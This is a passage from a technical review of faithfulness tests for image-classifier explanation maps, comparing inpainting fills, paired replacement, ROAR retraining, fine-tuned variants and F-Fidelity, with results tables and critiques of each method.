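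If faithfulness means reflecting what the classifier relies on, the map that marks only the left patch is the faithful one, and a test with a perfect inpainter can't confirm it. Removing larger regions helps a little, because the inpainter has less left to restore them from. In the example, removing both patches lowers the output but doesn't show which patch mattered.

Inpainting reduces distribution shift but makes the test less sensitive to evidence that the rest of the image repeats. How much this matters depends on the photograph, because an inpainting model can easily restore half a car wheel from the other half but can't easily restore a small bird from the branch it sits on.

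### Early tests with generated fills

Chang and colleagues mainly used inpainting to make explanation maps. Their method, FIDO, searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high when an inpainter fills in the rest. They also used inpainting in a removal test on 1,533 ImageNet photographs. They replaced pixels in each map's order and counted how many it took to lower the score by a given amount. FIDO maps made with the same inpainter as the test needed the fewest replacements.

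They concede that these maps may be better adapted to the test. But FIDO maps made with two other fills that depend on the surroundings also beat maps made with blur or random colours, so using the same fill for the map and the test can't explain the whole advantage. The comparison still isn't neutral, because all three kinds of map are made by filling gaps from their surroundings, as the test does.

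In another experiment, Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs. The classifier stayed more confident in the right class when the pixels were replaced with generated fills than with blur, noise or the mean colour. They conclude that the generated images were more natural, which is probably true. But the inpainter may also have redrawn some of the missing evidence, and the higher confidence could come from either.

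Agarwal and Nguyen tested this more directly by removing whole objects. When an inpainter replaced the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, Inception-v3 still classified 8.9 per cent of them correctly. Accuracy was about three times as high when the bird was blurred and about one and a half times as high when it was greyed out, although they write that objects were three times more recognisable in both cases. Noise lowered accuracy further than inpainting did, but an inpainted picture looks more natural, so a low score is less likely to be an artifact.

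Their inpainter had learned only to continue a scene behind a missing object, so it did much worse when they removed the background and kept the bird. In a check on 50 photographs, it filled the background with feathers and beaks copied from the bird.

This failure limits which tests can use such an inpainter. An insertion curve starts from an almost empty image, which gives the inpainter little to extend. If the tester removes the least relevant pixels first, the background usually goes early, and the inpainter may then add new evidence for the class. The inpainter works better when the tester removes the most relevant pixels first, at least while the removed area is small and lies on the object.

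### Removing whole parts

Badisa and Channappayya (2024), in *Inpainting the Gaps*, removed named parts of objects instead of arbitrary pixels. They took the idea from a benchmark of synthetic birds rendered with and without each part, and applied it to real photographs from PartImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with outlines of each object's parts. They used an inpainter called MI-GAN to fill in up to 32 combinations of missing parts per photograph, then tested eight kinds of explanation map on four vision transformers.

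Badisa and Channappayya chose their inpainter by comparing six candidates by eye. They wanted background in the gap, so they rejected LaMa and ZITS, which rebuilt the missing parts. MI-GAN was better at erasing them. But if a dog's body is visible and its head is missing, a head is the most plausible content, so the rejected inpainters may have been closer to the conditional expectation. Erasing a part tests how the classifier responds when that part is absent from the scene, not when the hidden content is unknown, which would require averaging over plausible contents.

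One of their measures removes a single part at a time and correlates the drop in the classifier's score with the part's importance, which is the sum of its pixels' scores. They rescale the average rank correlation $\rho$ to $(1+\rho)/2$. On the standard base-sized transformer, the best method scored 0.712 and the worst 0.652, which correspond to correlations of 0.42 and 0.30. Most methods' scores were closer together than these two.

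Another measure removes parts of the image in the map's order of importance and averages the accuracy over the removal steps. On the same transformer, accuracy averaged 22 to 24 per cent when the most important parts were removed first and 25 to 27 per cent when the least important were removed first. These gaps are small, and the comparison includes no random map to judge them against.

In some results, accuracy was higher after removing the parts scored as most important than after removing those scored as least important, the reverse of what a good explanation should produce. On a transformer pretrained with MAE, which hides part of every training image, average accuracy was 30.6 per cent after removing the parts that the CAM method scored highest and 25.9 per cent after removing those it scored lowest. CAM's maps may be poor for that network. The measure could also contribute, because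 it ranks parts by their average score per pixel, so a small part can come first even if removing it changes little.

With inpainting, a method called Beyond Intuition lost the lead it had with blanked pixels, and plain attention maps came out slightly ahead on two measures for a transformer pretrained with DINO. Badisa and Channappayya conclude that blanking had given some methods an unfair advantage. They may be right, but the attention maps led by only 0.05 percentage points on one of those measures, so the new ranking isn't secure either.

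### The Stable Diffusion test

The test that Cohen and colleagues proposed in April 2025 doesn't average over plausible contents. It uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from a text prompt, to turn the highlighted area into evidence for a different class. The procedure is as follows:

1. Find the classifier's second-ranked class for the photograph, and skip the photograph if Stable Diffusion can't draw that class well enough.
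2. Average the explanation map over patches of 16 by 16 pixels, because Stable Diffusion handles scattered single pixels badly.
3. Remove the highest-scored patches, starting with 10 per cent of the image and going up to 50 per cent.
4. At each step, let Stable Diffusion fill the gaps with the second class's name as the prompt.
5. Give the step a score of zero unless the classifier now ranks the second class first. If it does, the score is a weight between 0 and 1.

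The test stops at 50 per cent because Stable Diffusion often adds another object when it has more space to fill. A higher score is better, and the area under the curve of average scores summarises the result.

The weight is meant to check that the new content caused the change of class. Cohen and colleagues apply the explanation method again, this time to the second class, before and after the edit:

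$$w = \frac{|T' \cap (T \cup M)|}{|T'|}$$

$T$ is the set of highest-scored pixels for the second class in the original image, $T'$ is the same set for the edited image, and $M$ is the area that Stable Diffusion filled. Suppose $T'$ has 20 patches, of which 12 are in $M$, 3 more are in $T$, and 5 are elsewhere. The weight is then (12 + 3)/20, or 0.75.

The weight depends on the method under test, which is a weakness. A useless method that always highlights the centre of the image has $T' = T$, so it gets the full weight whenever the class changes. A method that draws new random scores each time gets an expected weight of $1-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of the image removed. This is only 0.19 when 10 per cent is removed. A method can therefore gain weight by being consistent as well as by being faithful. When Cohen and colleagues left the weight out, the explanation methods' scores moved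 closer together.

To compare their test with simpler ones, they rescaled each test's results so that the worst explanation method scored 0 and the best scored 1. They then measured the distance between the average method and random scores:

| Fill used by the test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs) | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
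| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Stable Diffusion separated real maps from random ones best on all three convolutional networks, although blur came close on ResNet-50. Blur did slightly better on the transformer. The rescaled results don't show how large the original differences were. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a test that ranked random scores above the real maps could also get a high figure.

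The shape of the maps may account for some of the separation. Stable Diffusion can paint a new animal into one large gap much more easily than into many scattered patches, so a solid but unfaithful map might beat random scores. This could also partly explain why Grad-CAM and FullGrad did better in the test on convolutional networks than SmoothGrad, whose maps are scattered. A blob in the centre of the image would have been a useful additional control.

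Cohen and colleagues then asked people which maps they preferred. For ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, they sampled ten photographs per simple fill on which the Stable Diffusion test and the test using that fill ranked different maps higher. Participants saw both maps and chose which better matched the image and the predicted class. The 22 participants gave 656 answers, about 30 each. A large majority of the answers favoured the map that the Stable Diffusion test ranked higher. Agreement between participants was high, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

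When the tests disagreed, participants in the study found the maps that scored higher on the inpainting test more convincing. The study included no cases where the tests agreed, so it doesn't measure how well either test predicts human preferences overall. The result measures only plausibility, because the participants didn't know what the classifier had used, although Cohen and colleagues also take it as a sign of better faithfulness.

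### Fills that restore or add evidence

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) object that inpainting can put back the evidence a test has just removed. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so a deletion test starts by removing some of it, and the inpainter paints more snow in its place. When the test later removes the dog, the inpainter probably fills that gap with snow too. The husky score stays high throughout, so the faithful map gets a bad result.

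The inpainter is working correctly here, since more snow is the most plausible content. This is a realistic case of the problem with the two agreeing patches. It's particularly serious because one of the main reasons to make explanation maps is to discover when a classifier relies on the background.

Cohen and colleagues name another class in the prompt, which forces some change in the filled pixels. But the prompt names an object, so Stable Diffusion might add a second animal to the snow and leave plenty of snow around it. The test is better suited to classifiers that rely on the object than on its background.

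An inpainter's errors can also affect Shapley values. Suppose the inpainter in the earlier example painted ones 90 per cent of the time, instead of half, when both patches were missing. The average output would be 0.9, and each patch's Shapley value would fall from 0.25 to 0.05, although neither the classifier nor the image had changed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only be as good as the generative model's estimate of what belongs in the gap.

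Rare classes are a likely source of such errors. Cohen and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate 20 images of every ImageNet class and kept only the classes for which the classifier recognised at least half of the images. This left 661 of the 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG, and 704 for the vision transformer. Their test skips every photograph whose second-ranked class was dropped. Many of the dropped classes are probably species or breeds that differ only in small details, where it would be most useful to know which details the classifier relies on.

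Picard and colleagues propose a fill that doesn't depend on the photograph. They optimise an image until the classifier's last hidden layer outputs zero, so the image should carry no evidence for any class. In their measurements, this fill removed information with less distribution shift than the simple fills. However, the optimisation only controls the response to the complete fill image, and a photograph with a few patches of it pasted in could still produce artifacts. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) suggests replacing generated fills with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features, made statistically, that preserve the correlations between them.

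Inpainting is also slow. The program that Agarwal and Nguyen used took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor. At that speed, a test with ten steps on 2,000 photographs takes about 67 minutes for each explanation method. Removing the 50,176 pixels of a single photograph one at a time would take almost three hours. Diffusion models are usually slower, and Cohen and colleagues list running time among the limits of their test.

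### The explanation method's reference image

Methods such as Integrated Gradients compute their scores relative to a reference image. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that these scores are only meaningful relative to that image, so a test that fills the removed pixels with anything else is biased. They add that filling the pixels with a generative model makes it impossible to control precisely what the test changes.

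An inpainting test can penalize an Integrated Gradients map that correctly measures each pixel's effect relative to black, because the test measures the effect relative to a plausible fill. Suppose a classifier adds up two pixels with values of 0.9 and 0.5. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.5, which are exactly the drops in output that a black fill would cause. If an inpainter instead fills the brighter pixel with 0.8 and the darker one with 0.1, the drops are 0.1 and 0.4, so the test ranks the darker pixel higher.

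Picard and colleagues prove a related result for all linear classifiers. If the test sets removed pixels to zero, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion achieve the best possible deletion score. If it adds uniform noise to those pixels instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad achieve the best possible score.

Computing and testing a map with the same fill would remove the mismatch, but it would also favour methods built around that fill, as in the FIDO comparison. A tester who wants to know how the classifier responds to plausible changes can reasonably use inpainting for every method. A low score on that test would not show that a method with a black reference fails to explain the classifier's output relative to that reference.

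Giving Integrated Gradients a generated reference doesn't seem to improve its maps. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) ran two image generators backwards to obtain a noise image matched to each photograph, and used it as the reference. Across three datasets and two classifiers, ordinary random noise did as well or better on deletion and insertion. Swapping the matched references between photographs even improved the deletion scores. These references were noise, not filled gaps, so the result is only weak evidence about using inpainting to fill removed pixels in a test. It does suggest that a generative model should beat a simple alternative before anyone credits it with an improvement.

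### Pixels from a paired photograph

Generated fills are unusable for some classifiers. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a detector of AI-generated photographs in product reviews. If a tester removes a suspicious region and a diffusion model fills the gap, the new pixels contain the traces that the detector looks for. The detector's score could then rise even though real evidence was removed, which would make a faithful map look wrong.

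Kuturin and colleagues propose using real pixels from a paired image. They collected 368 sets, each with an original photograph, a version edited by an AI tool, and a mask of the area the tool was asked to change. The tester can replace the region that a map highlights in the edited version with the original pixels. If the detector's score falls, the region contained evidence of the edit. Kuturin and colleagues credit Goyal and colleagues (2019) with the operation and Eckstein and colleagues (2021) with using it to evaluate maps.

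Paired replacement needs no generative model and shows which differences between the two images affect the score. It also avoids the husky problem if the pair differs in the relevant background. But it requires an original that lines up with the edited image, so it can't be used on fully generated photographs, which have no original. In 15 of the 368 sets, the tool had regenerated the whole frame, so the original pixels might not fit at the edges of the region.

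Kuturin and colleagues say they adopt paired replacement, but the test results they report use blur, with the mean colour as a check. With blur, 12 of 17 maps beat random scores on 200 edited photographs. On an earlier detector, a method that removes superpixels scored 0.76 below random with blur and 2.36 above it with the mean colour. Both confidence intervals included zero, so this is weak evidence that changing the fill reverses the result. No one has yet measured how paired replacement would rank the same maps.

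Suitable pairs are also rare outside image editing. A fixed camera could photograph a scene with and without an object, and a hospital could compare scans taken before and after a disease appeared, although other things would change between the scans. Agarwal and Nguyen note that for most photographs, nobody can go back and remove the object from the scene.

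## Retraining the classifier on edited images

A tester can train a classifier on edited images instead of making the images look more natural. A network that has learned from photographs with grey holes should no longer react to the holes themselves, so a loss of accuracy should reflect missing evidence. Hooker and colleagues based a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR) on this idea. They argue that a fill is uninformative only once the network has learned to treat it that way.

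"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested whether retraining was necessary by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs was right 76.68 per cent of the time on intact test images, but only 0.5 per cent of the time on edited ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on edited photographs reached 63.53 per cent. Retraining therefore undid about five sixths of the drop, which suggests that most of it came from the unfamiliar look of the images. The result also shows that photographs contain a lot of redundant information, since a random tenth of the pixels was enough for most of the original accuracy.

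### How ROAR works

The test has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original photographs and make an explanation map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10 per cent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the edited training images, and measure its accuracy on the edited test images. Do this five times and average the results.
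4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels removed.

A map is better if removing its highest-scored pixels leads to lower accuracy after retraining. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explanation methods and variants on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They also ran a version that kept the highest-scored pixels and removed the rest. They made 540 edited datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

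With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the new networks reached these accuracies, in per cent:

| Map used for removal | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
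| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The last two rows use gradient maps. Removing the pixels that the three basic methods or ordinary SmoothGrad scored highest did less damage than removing random pixels. Only squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad clearly beat the control maps.

Hooker and colleagues concluded that the basic methods are no better than a random guess. But a map with no information about the evidence should do about as well as random scores, and the maps from these methods did clearly worse. They must therefore contain some information, but they rank the pixels in an order that scores poorly on this test.

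### A new network can use different evidence

A reviewer of the conference paper by Hooker and colleagues asked what ROAR measures, since an explanation map describes one network and ROAR trains many others. In the reviewer's example, a network classifies handwritten digits using only telltale pixels in the corner of the image, so a faithful map marks the corner. After the tester removes the corner from every image, a new network learns to recognise the digits themselves, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores badly. A map that marked both the corner and the digit would score better, even though the original network never used the digit.

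Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original but argue that the results are still meaningful. If accuracy falls, they say, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't, either the network did not use those pixels or other pixels repeat the same information.

The first part of this reply is too optimistic. A fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones can't replace, but the original network may not have used that information. Someone who outlined the objects by hand, without running the network, could produce maps that do well on ROAR.

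When an image contains the same information more than once, Hooker and colleagues recommend looking at several levels of removal. Accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. That drop can show that copies exist, but not which one the original classifier used. In the earlier example of two patches that always agree, the classifier used only the left one. If the tester removes either patch and retrains, the new classifier uses the other and is always right. If the tester removes both, the new classifier is right half the time. ROAR therefore gives the same result whichever patch the map ranks first, as does a test with a perfect inpainter.

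Hooker and colleagues accept that ROAR fails for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a simple rule that uses only one of two redundant features. For such models, random scores can beat the best possible ranking. They recommend hiding the ignored inputs before retraining, or recomputing the maps after every round of training. They consider both steps unnecessary for neural networks, because every input can contribute. But a neural network can also give an input almost no weight. And a tester who already knew which inputs to hide would have less need for the map.

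### The check with 16 features

To validate ROAR, Hooker and colleagues used artificial data in which only four of 16 features carry information about the class:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The sign of $z$ determines the class, and only the first four entries of the vector $a$ are nonzero. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features in fixed proportions $d$, and $\epsilon$ is weaker noise.

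Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell early without retraining, so this order looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 75 per cent of the features and reached the informative ones. They took this as evidence that ROAR identifies a bad ranking and that the test without retraining does not.

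The result has another possible interpretation. The 12 features carry no information about the class on their own, but a least-squares model normally gives them weight because they help it subtract $\eta$. They are suppressor variables, like the bare wall that helped a classifier cancel out lamplight. Removing them hurts the original model, which relies on them, but a retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel most of the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another.

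The toy check therefore shows only that ROAR can find the features that carry information about the class, which here differ from the features a given model relies on.

### Why negative scores matter

One result on Food-101 helps explain why so many maps did worse than random. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the 10 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest, new networks reached 83.30 per cent accuracy. Keeping only the lowest-scored 10 per cent gave 83.14 per cent, a random 10 per cent gave about 68 per cent, and intact images gave 84.54 per cent. The highest- and lowest-scored pixels were therefore both far more useful than random ones, although the shape of the removed area may have revealed some of the classes.

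The lowest scores on such a map are strongly negative. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes the most negative ones last. Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue and show that removal can even make these pixels more informative.

Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 photographs each, and snow appears in 80 photographs of wolves, 20 of dogs and no others. Snow is stronger evidence for "wolf" than for "dog", so the maps give it positive scores in the wolf photographs and negative scores in the dog photographs. The tester removes the highest-scored pixels, which takes the snow out of the wolf photographs and leaves it in the dog photographs. This raises the share of snowy photographs that show dogs from 20 per cent to 100 per cent.

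A new network can use snow as a perfect indicator of a dog. The mutual information between snow and "dog", which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, rises from about 0.007 to 0.069 bits. This example assumes that every map gives snow the expected sign, and real maps are less consistent. But accurate maps create the new clue, so ROAR can penalize a method for producing them.

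Negative scores can also fall on the object itself. In Cai and colleagues' digit examples, the negative pixels of a 7 formed a 1, and those of a 9 formed a 4. Softmax can also cause this, because a map of a class's probability can give a negative score to a pixel that raises that class's logit, as with the patch of fur and "tabby".

The sign issue also makes ROAR's comparison between methods unfair. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad have no negative scores, so removing their highest-scored pixels removes strong evidence of both signs. For the basic methods, it removes only the strong positive evidence. In an appendix, Hooker and colleagues squared the basic maps without averaging noisy copies, and all three then did slightly better than random scores. Signs can therefore explain why the basic methods lost to random scores, but not why squared SmoothGrad lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 11 per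 cent. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, and left the reason for later research. Part of the reason may be that smooth, compact maps do better on this test.

### Keeping the important pixels

The simplest remedy is to rank pixels by the size of their scores and ignore the signs. Cai and colleagues think this helps but still leaves redundant evidence that the original network ignored. They prefer to keep the highest-scored pixels, remove the rest and retrain. If the map is good, the retrained classifier should have high accuracy. This test is less demanding because the map only has to highlight enough of the evidence rather than all of it.

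Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the highest-scored pixels, but found that this barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seemed to separate them better only because it mixed signed and unsigned maps. They compared the two tests using signed maps on handwritten digits and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. In the table, "lowest" is the accuracy after ROAR removes all but the lowest-scored tenth of the pixels, and "highest" is the accuracy after the other test removes all but the highest-scored tenth.

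| Map | Digits, lowest | Digits, highest | CIFAR-10, lowest | CIFAR-10, highest | STL-10, lowest | STL-10, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 78.62 | 78.62 | 63.34 | 63.34 | 60.19 | 60.19 |
| Gradient | 88.93 | 94.38 | 74.05 | 72.58 | 62.16 | 60.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.30 | 97.34 | 84.16 | 83.45 | 65.85 | 62.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.02 | 98.99 | 79.54 | 83.86 | 60.66 | 71.99 |

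Every method looks worse than random on ROAR but better than random when the tester keeps the highest-scored pixels. In the second test, Integrated Gradients comes first on all three datasets.

The "highest" columns can be misleading on their own. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's top tenth of pixels gives 83.45 per cent accuracy, 20 points above random, but its bottom tenth gives 84.16. SmoothGrad therefore identifies useful pixels without showing which way they count. Cai and colleagues suggest reading the two tests together, because a good map's top tenth should be more useful than its bottom tenth. Integrated Gradients passes this check on all three datasets, while the gradient and SmoothGrad pass it only on the digits.

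### Retraining only the last layer

ROAR needs explanation maps for the whole training set and then many full training runs. Cai and colleagues propose fine-tuning the original network instead, which means adjusting it briefly on the edited images. In the version that takes the least computation, they adjust only the classification head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. They use 10 per cent of the training images and 10 per cent of the training time, which reduces the work by a factor of 100.

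Retraining only the head keeps the test closer to the network that the map explains, because the other layers don't change. A new head can't use evidence that those layers never learned to detect, but it can use features that the old head didn't use. For example, if the hidden layers detect both snow and pointed ears, and the old head recognised huskies only by the snow, the new head can use the ears instead.

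Cai and colleagues used this version to compare six methods on ImageNet. They plotted one accuracy curve for keeping the highest-scored pixels and another for removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. They rated each method by the area between the two curves. A larger area is better, and random pixel scores give an area of zero.

| Method | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
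| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

SwinT is a vision transformer. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many reference images. The smoothed version also adds noise to the images along the path from each reference. It did best on both networks. Ordinary Integrated Gradients was barely better than random on SwinT.

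Cai and colleagues suggest two reasons for that failure. The output may hardly change along most of the path, so uninformative gradients dominate the average, or the effects of different pixels may cancel out. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two inputs equal, so the gradient is zero all along the path and both inputs score zero, but changing either input alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off this line, which may be why the smoothed version works better.

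On theoretical grounds, Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient. They treat their results' agreement with this order as evidence for their test. But they fill the removed pixels with the reference image of Integrated Gradients, which gives that method an advantage and weakens the comparison.

Keeping the highest-scored pixels doesn't fully avoid the sign issue either, because it removes the most negative pixels first. Cai and colleagues reported that removing the 10 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad scored lowest reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 50.53 per cent, while removing a random 10 per cent left it at 60.92 per cent. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the change in pixel value, so its signs are more meaningful, which probably explains part of its lead over SmoothGrad.

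Adjusting only the head also leaves much of the distribution shift in place, because the hidden layers still process images unlike any they were trained on. Retraining was supposed to solve this problem. With a random 90 per cent of the pixels removed, accuracy was 12.98 per cent when only the head was adjusted, compared with 63.53 per cent in Hooker and colleagues' fully retrained networks. The fills and training details differ, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

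### Training once with random patches missing

If the regions removed from the training images are chosen at random, a tester can train one network to test every explanation method, because the regions depend on neither the explanation map nor the class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) uses this approach in its in-domain single-deletion score.

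They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the network for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. Half of the training images are intact, and the other half have one random patch filled with zeros. To test a map, they remove each patch in turn from the intact image and record how far the class logit falls. They then compare these drops with the map:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big(A_{n,1},\ldots,A_{n,16}\big),\ \big(\Delta_{n,1},\ldots,\Delta_{n,16}\big)\Big)$$

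$A_{n,m}$ is the sum of the map's scores in patch $m$ of image $n$, $\Delta_{n,m}$ is the drop in the logit when that patch is removed, and $r$ is the rank correlation. If four patches have drops of 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 and map sums of 1.2, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, the correlation is 0.8, because the two rankings differ only in the order of the second and third patches.

The training and test sets contain the same proportions of intact images and images with one missing patch, so the edited images are as familiar to the classifier as the intact ones. After retraining, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.12 to 76.92 per cent on intact images, and from 41.94 to 53.97 per cent on images missing the patch whose removal does the most damage.

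Among the general-purpose methods on ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with random reference values scored highest, at 0.255. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference 0.196, RISE 0.131 and the size of the plain gradient 0.127. All five correlations are low. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM led by 0.342 to 0.261, so fine-tuning the classifier on images with holes changed which method scored highest.

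These results conflict with ROAR. Squared smoothing turned Integrated Gradients into one of the better methods on ROAR, reducing accuracy on Food-101 from 80.87 to 27.81 per cent. On Hesse and colleagues' test, squared smoothing lowered the method's score from 0.196 to 0.075, and ignoring the signs without smoothing lowered it to 0.111.

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the signs of a map's values matter more after small edits and their sizes matter more after large ones. In support, they ran a deletion test and recomputed the map after every step, so that it always described an image close to the one under test. The signed versions of three methods then did better. The scoring also helps signed maps, because removing a patch that lowers the logit gives a negative drop, and a map without signs can't rank such patches last.

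Hesse and colleagues use a fine-tuned network, which lets them compare classifiers as well as explanation methods. BagNet-33 scored 0.797 with its built-in explanations, far above any method on ResNet-50. BagNet adds up evidence from small areas of the image, so the effect of removing a patch is easy to predict from that patch's contribution. Deeper ResNets scored lower than shallow ones with most methods. The maps for deeper networks may be less faithful, or patches may interact more in these networks, which a single score per patch can't express. Maps of logits also scored higher than maps of probabilities, unsurprisingly, since the test measures a drop in the logit.

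The ranking of the methods was stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with the rankings from two other fills and at least 0.996 across training runs. But with 64 finer patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare. The test also removes only one patch at a time, so it can miss redundant evidence, such as a cat's two eyes.

Hesse and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had changed the network's behaviour. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.047 and 0.193 respectively. This is reassuring, but comparing against a different architecture is a lenient test. A second ResNet-50 trained from another random start would have been a stricter baseline, since it could be equally accurate and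 still rely on different pixels.

Here the maps explain the fine-tuned network, which also scores the edited images. The main objection to ROAR therefore doesn't apply to conclusions about that network. A developer could use the fine-tuned network in place of the original, since it is at least as accurate on intact photographs.

### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, use random holes to test individual pixels. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with up to a tenth of the pixels missing. To test a map, they take the $s$ highest-scored pixels and remove a random selection of them. The number removed is

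$$k = \min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels in the image, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. In a 64-by-64 image, the top 30 per cent is about 1,229 pixels. Half of these would be 614, but the limit is about 410. Zheng and colleagues average the loss of accuracy over 50 random selections, then repeat the test on the remaining, lower-scored pixels. A good map should give a large loss in the first test and a small one in the second.

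Fine-tuning clearly taught the classifier to handle missing pixels. A ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 73.23 to 41.81 per cent when a random 10 per cent of the pixels were missing. The fine-tuned copy scored 72.97 per cent on such images and 73.10 per cent on intact ones.

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took maps from squared SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM and replaced increasing shares of each map with noise. A noisier map should get a worse score. The table uses rank correlation to show how closely the results matched this expected order when the test removed the highest-scored pixels. A value of −1 is a perfect match, and 1 means that noisier maps always got better scores.

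| Test | CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal, original network | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Partial random removal, original network | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR put the noisy Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the wrong order on CIFAR-100. F-Fidelity did much better there, though far from perfectly. But partial random removal got the other three cases right without fine-tuning, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing fewer pixels. All four tests ordered the maps correctly when they removed the lowest-scored pixels, which supports Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping the important pixels.

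Even with the limit on removed pixels, the test images don't exactly match the training images. If Grad-CAM highlights a solid region covering 20 per cent of an image, the test removes half of that region, or a tenth of the image. In training, the missing tenth was scattered over the whole image, so the network was rarely trained on a region with half its pixels missing. Hesse and colleagues' single patches are a closer match.

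Zheng and colleagues also use their score to estimate how many pixels matter. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, the loss should grow as $s$ increases, then shrink once $s$ includes many unimportant pixels that dilute the random selection. On images where a coloured digit filled 10 to 25 per cent of the picture, the curve flattened or changed direction near the digit's true size. Real photographs seldom divide so clearly into important and unimportant pixels.

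F-Fidelity is faster than ROAR because it fine-tunes the classifier only once and needs no maps for the training images. Testing two explanation methods on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 seconds with ROAR. At the same rates, testing ten methods would take about 2.3 hours with F-Fidelity and 10 hours with ROAR.

The maps explain the original network, but the fine-tuned copy scores the edited images, unlike in Hesse and colleagues' test. The conclusions therefore depend on how closely the copy resembles the original. Zheng and colleagues found that removing more pixels during fine-tuning made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original's predictions. They chose 10 per cent as a compromise and found that Grad-CAM maps of the two networks looked similar. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, even this setting lowered accuracy on intact images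 from 50.25 to 46.91 per cent, so the copy must have classified at least 3 per cent of the intact test images differently from the original.

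## When the shape of the removed area reveals the class

Suppose a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or right side of a photograph. A good map highlights the object. ROAR removes the highlighted pixels and trains a new network on the edited images. This leaves a grey hole on the left of every "left" photograph and on the right of every "right" one, so the new network can infer the side from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays at 100 per cent, and ROAR wrongly scores the map as poor.

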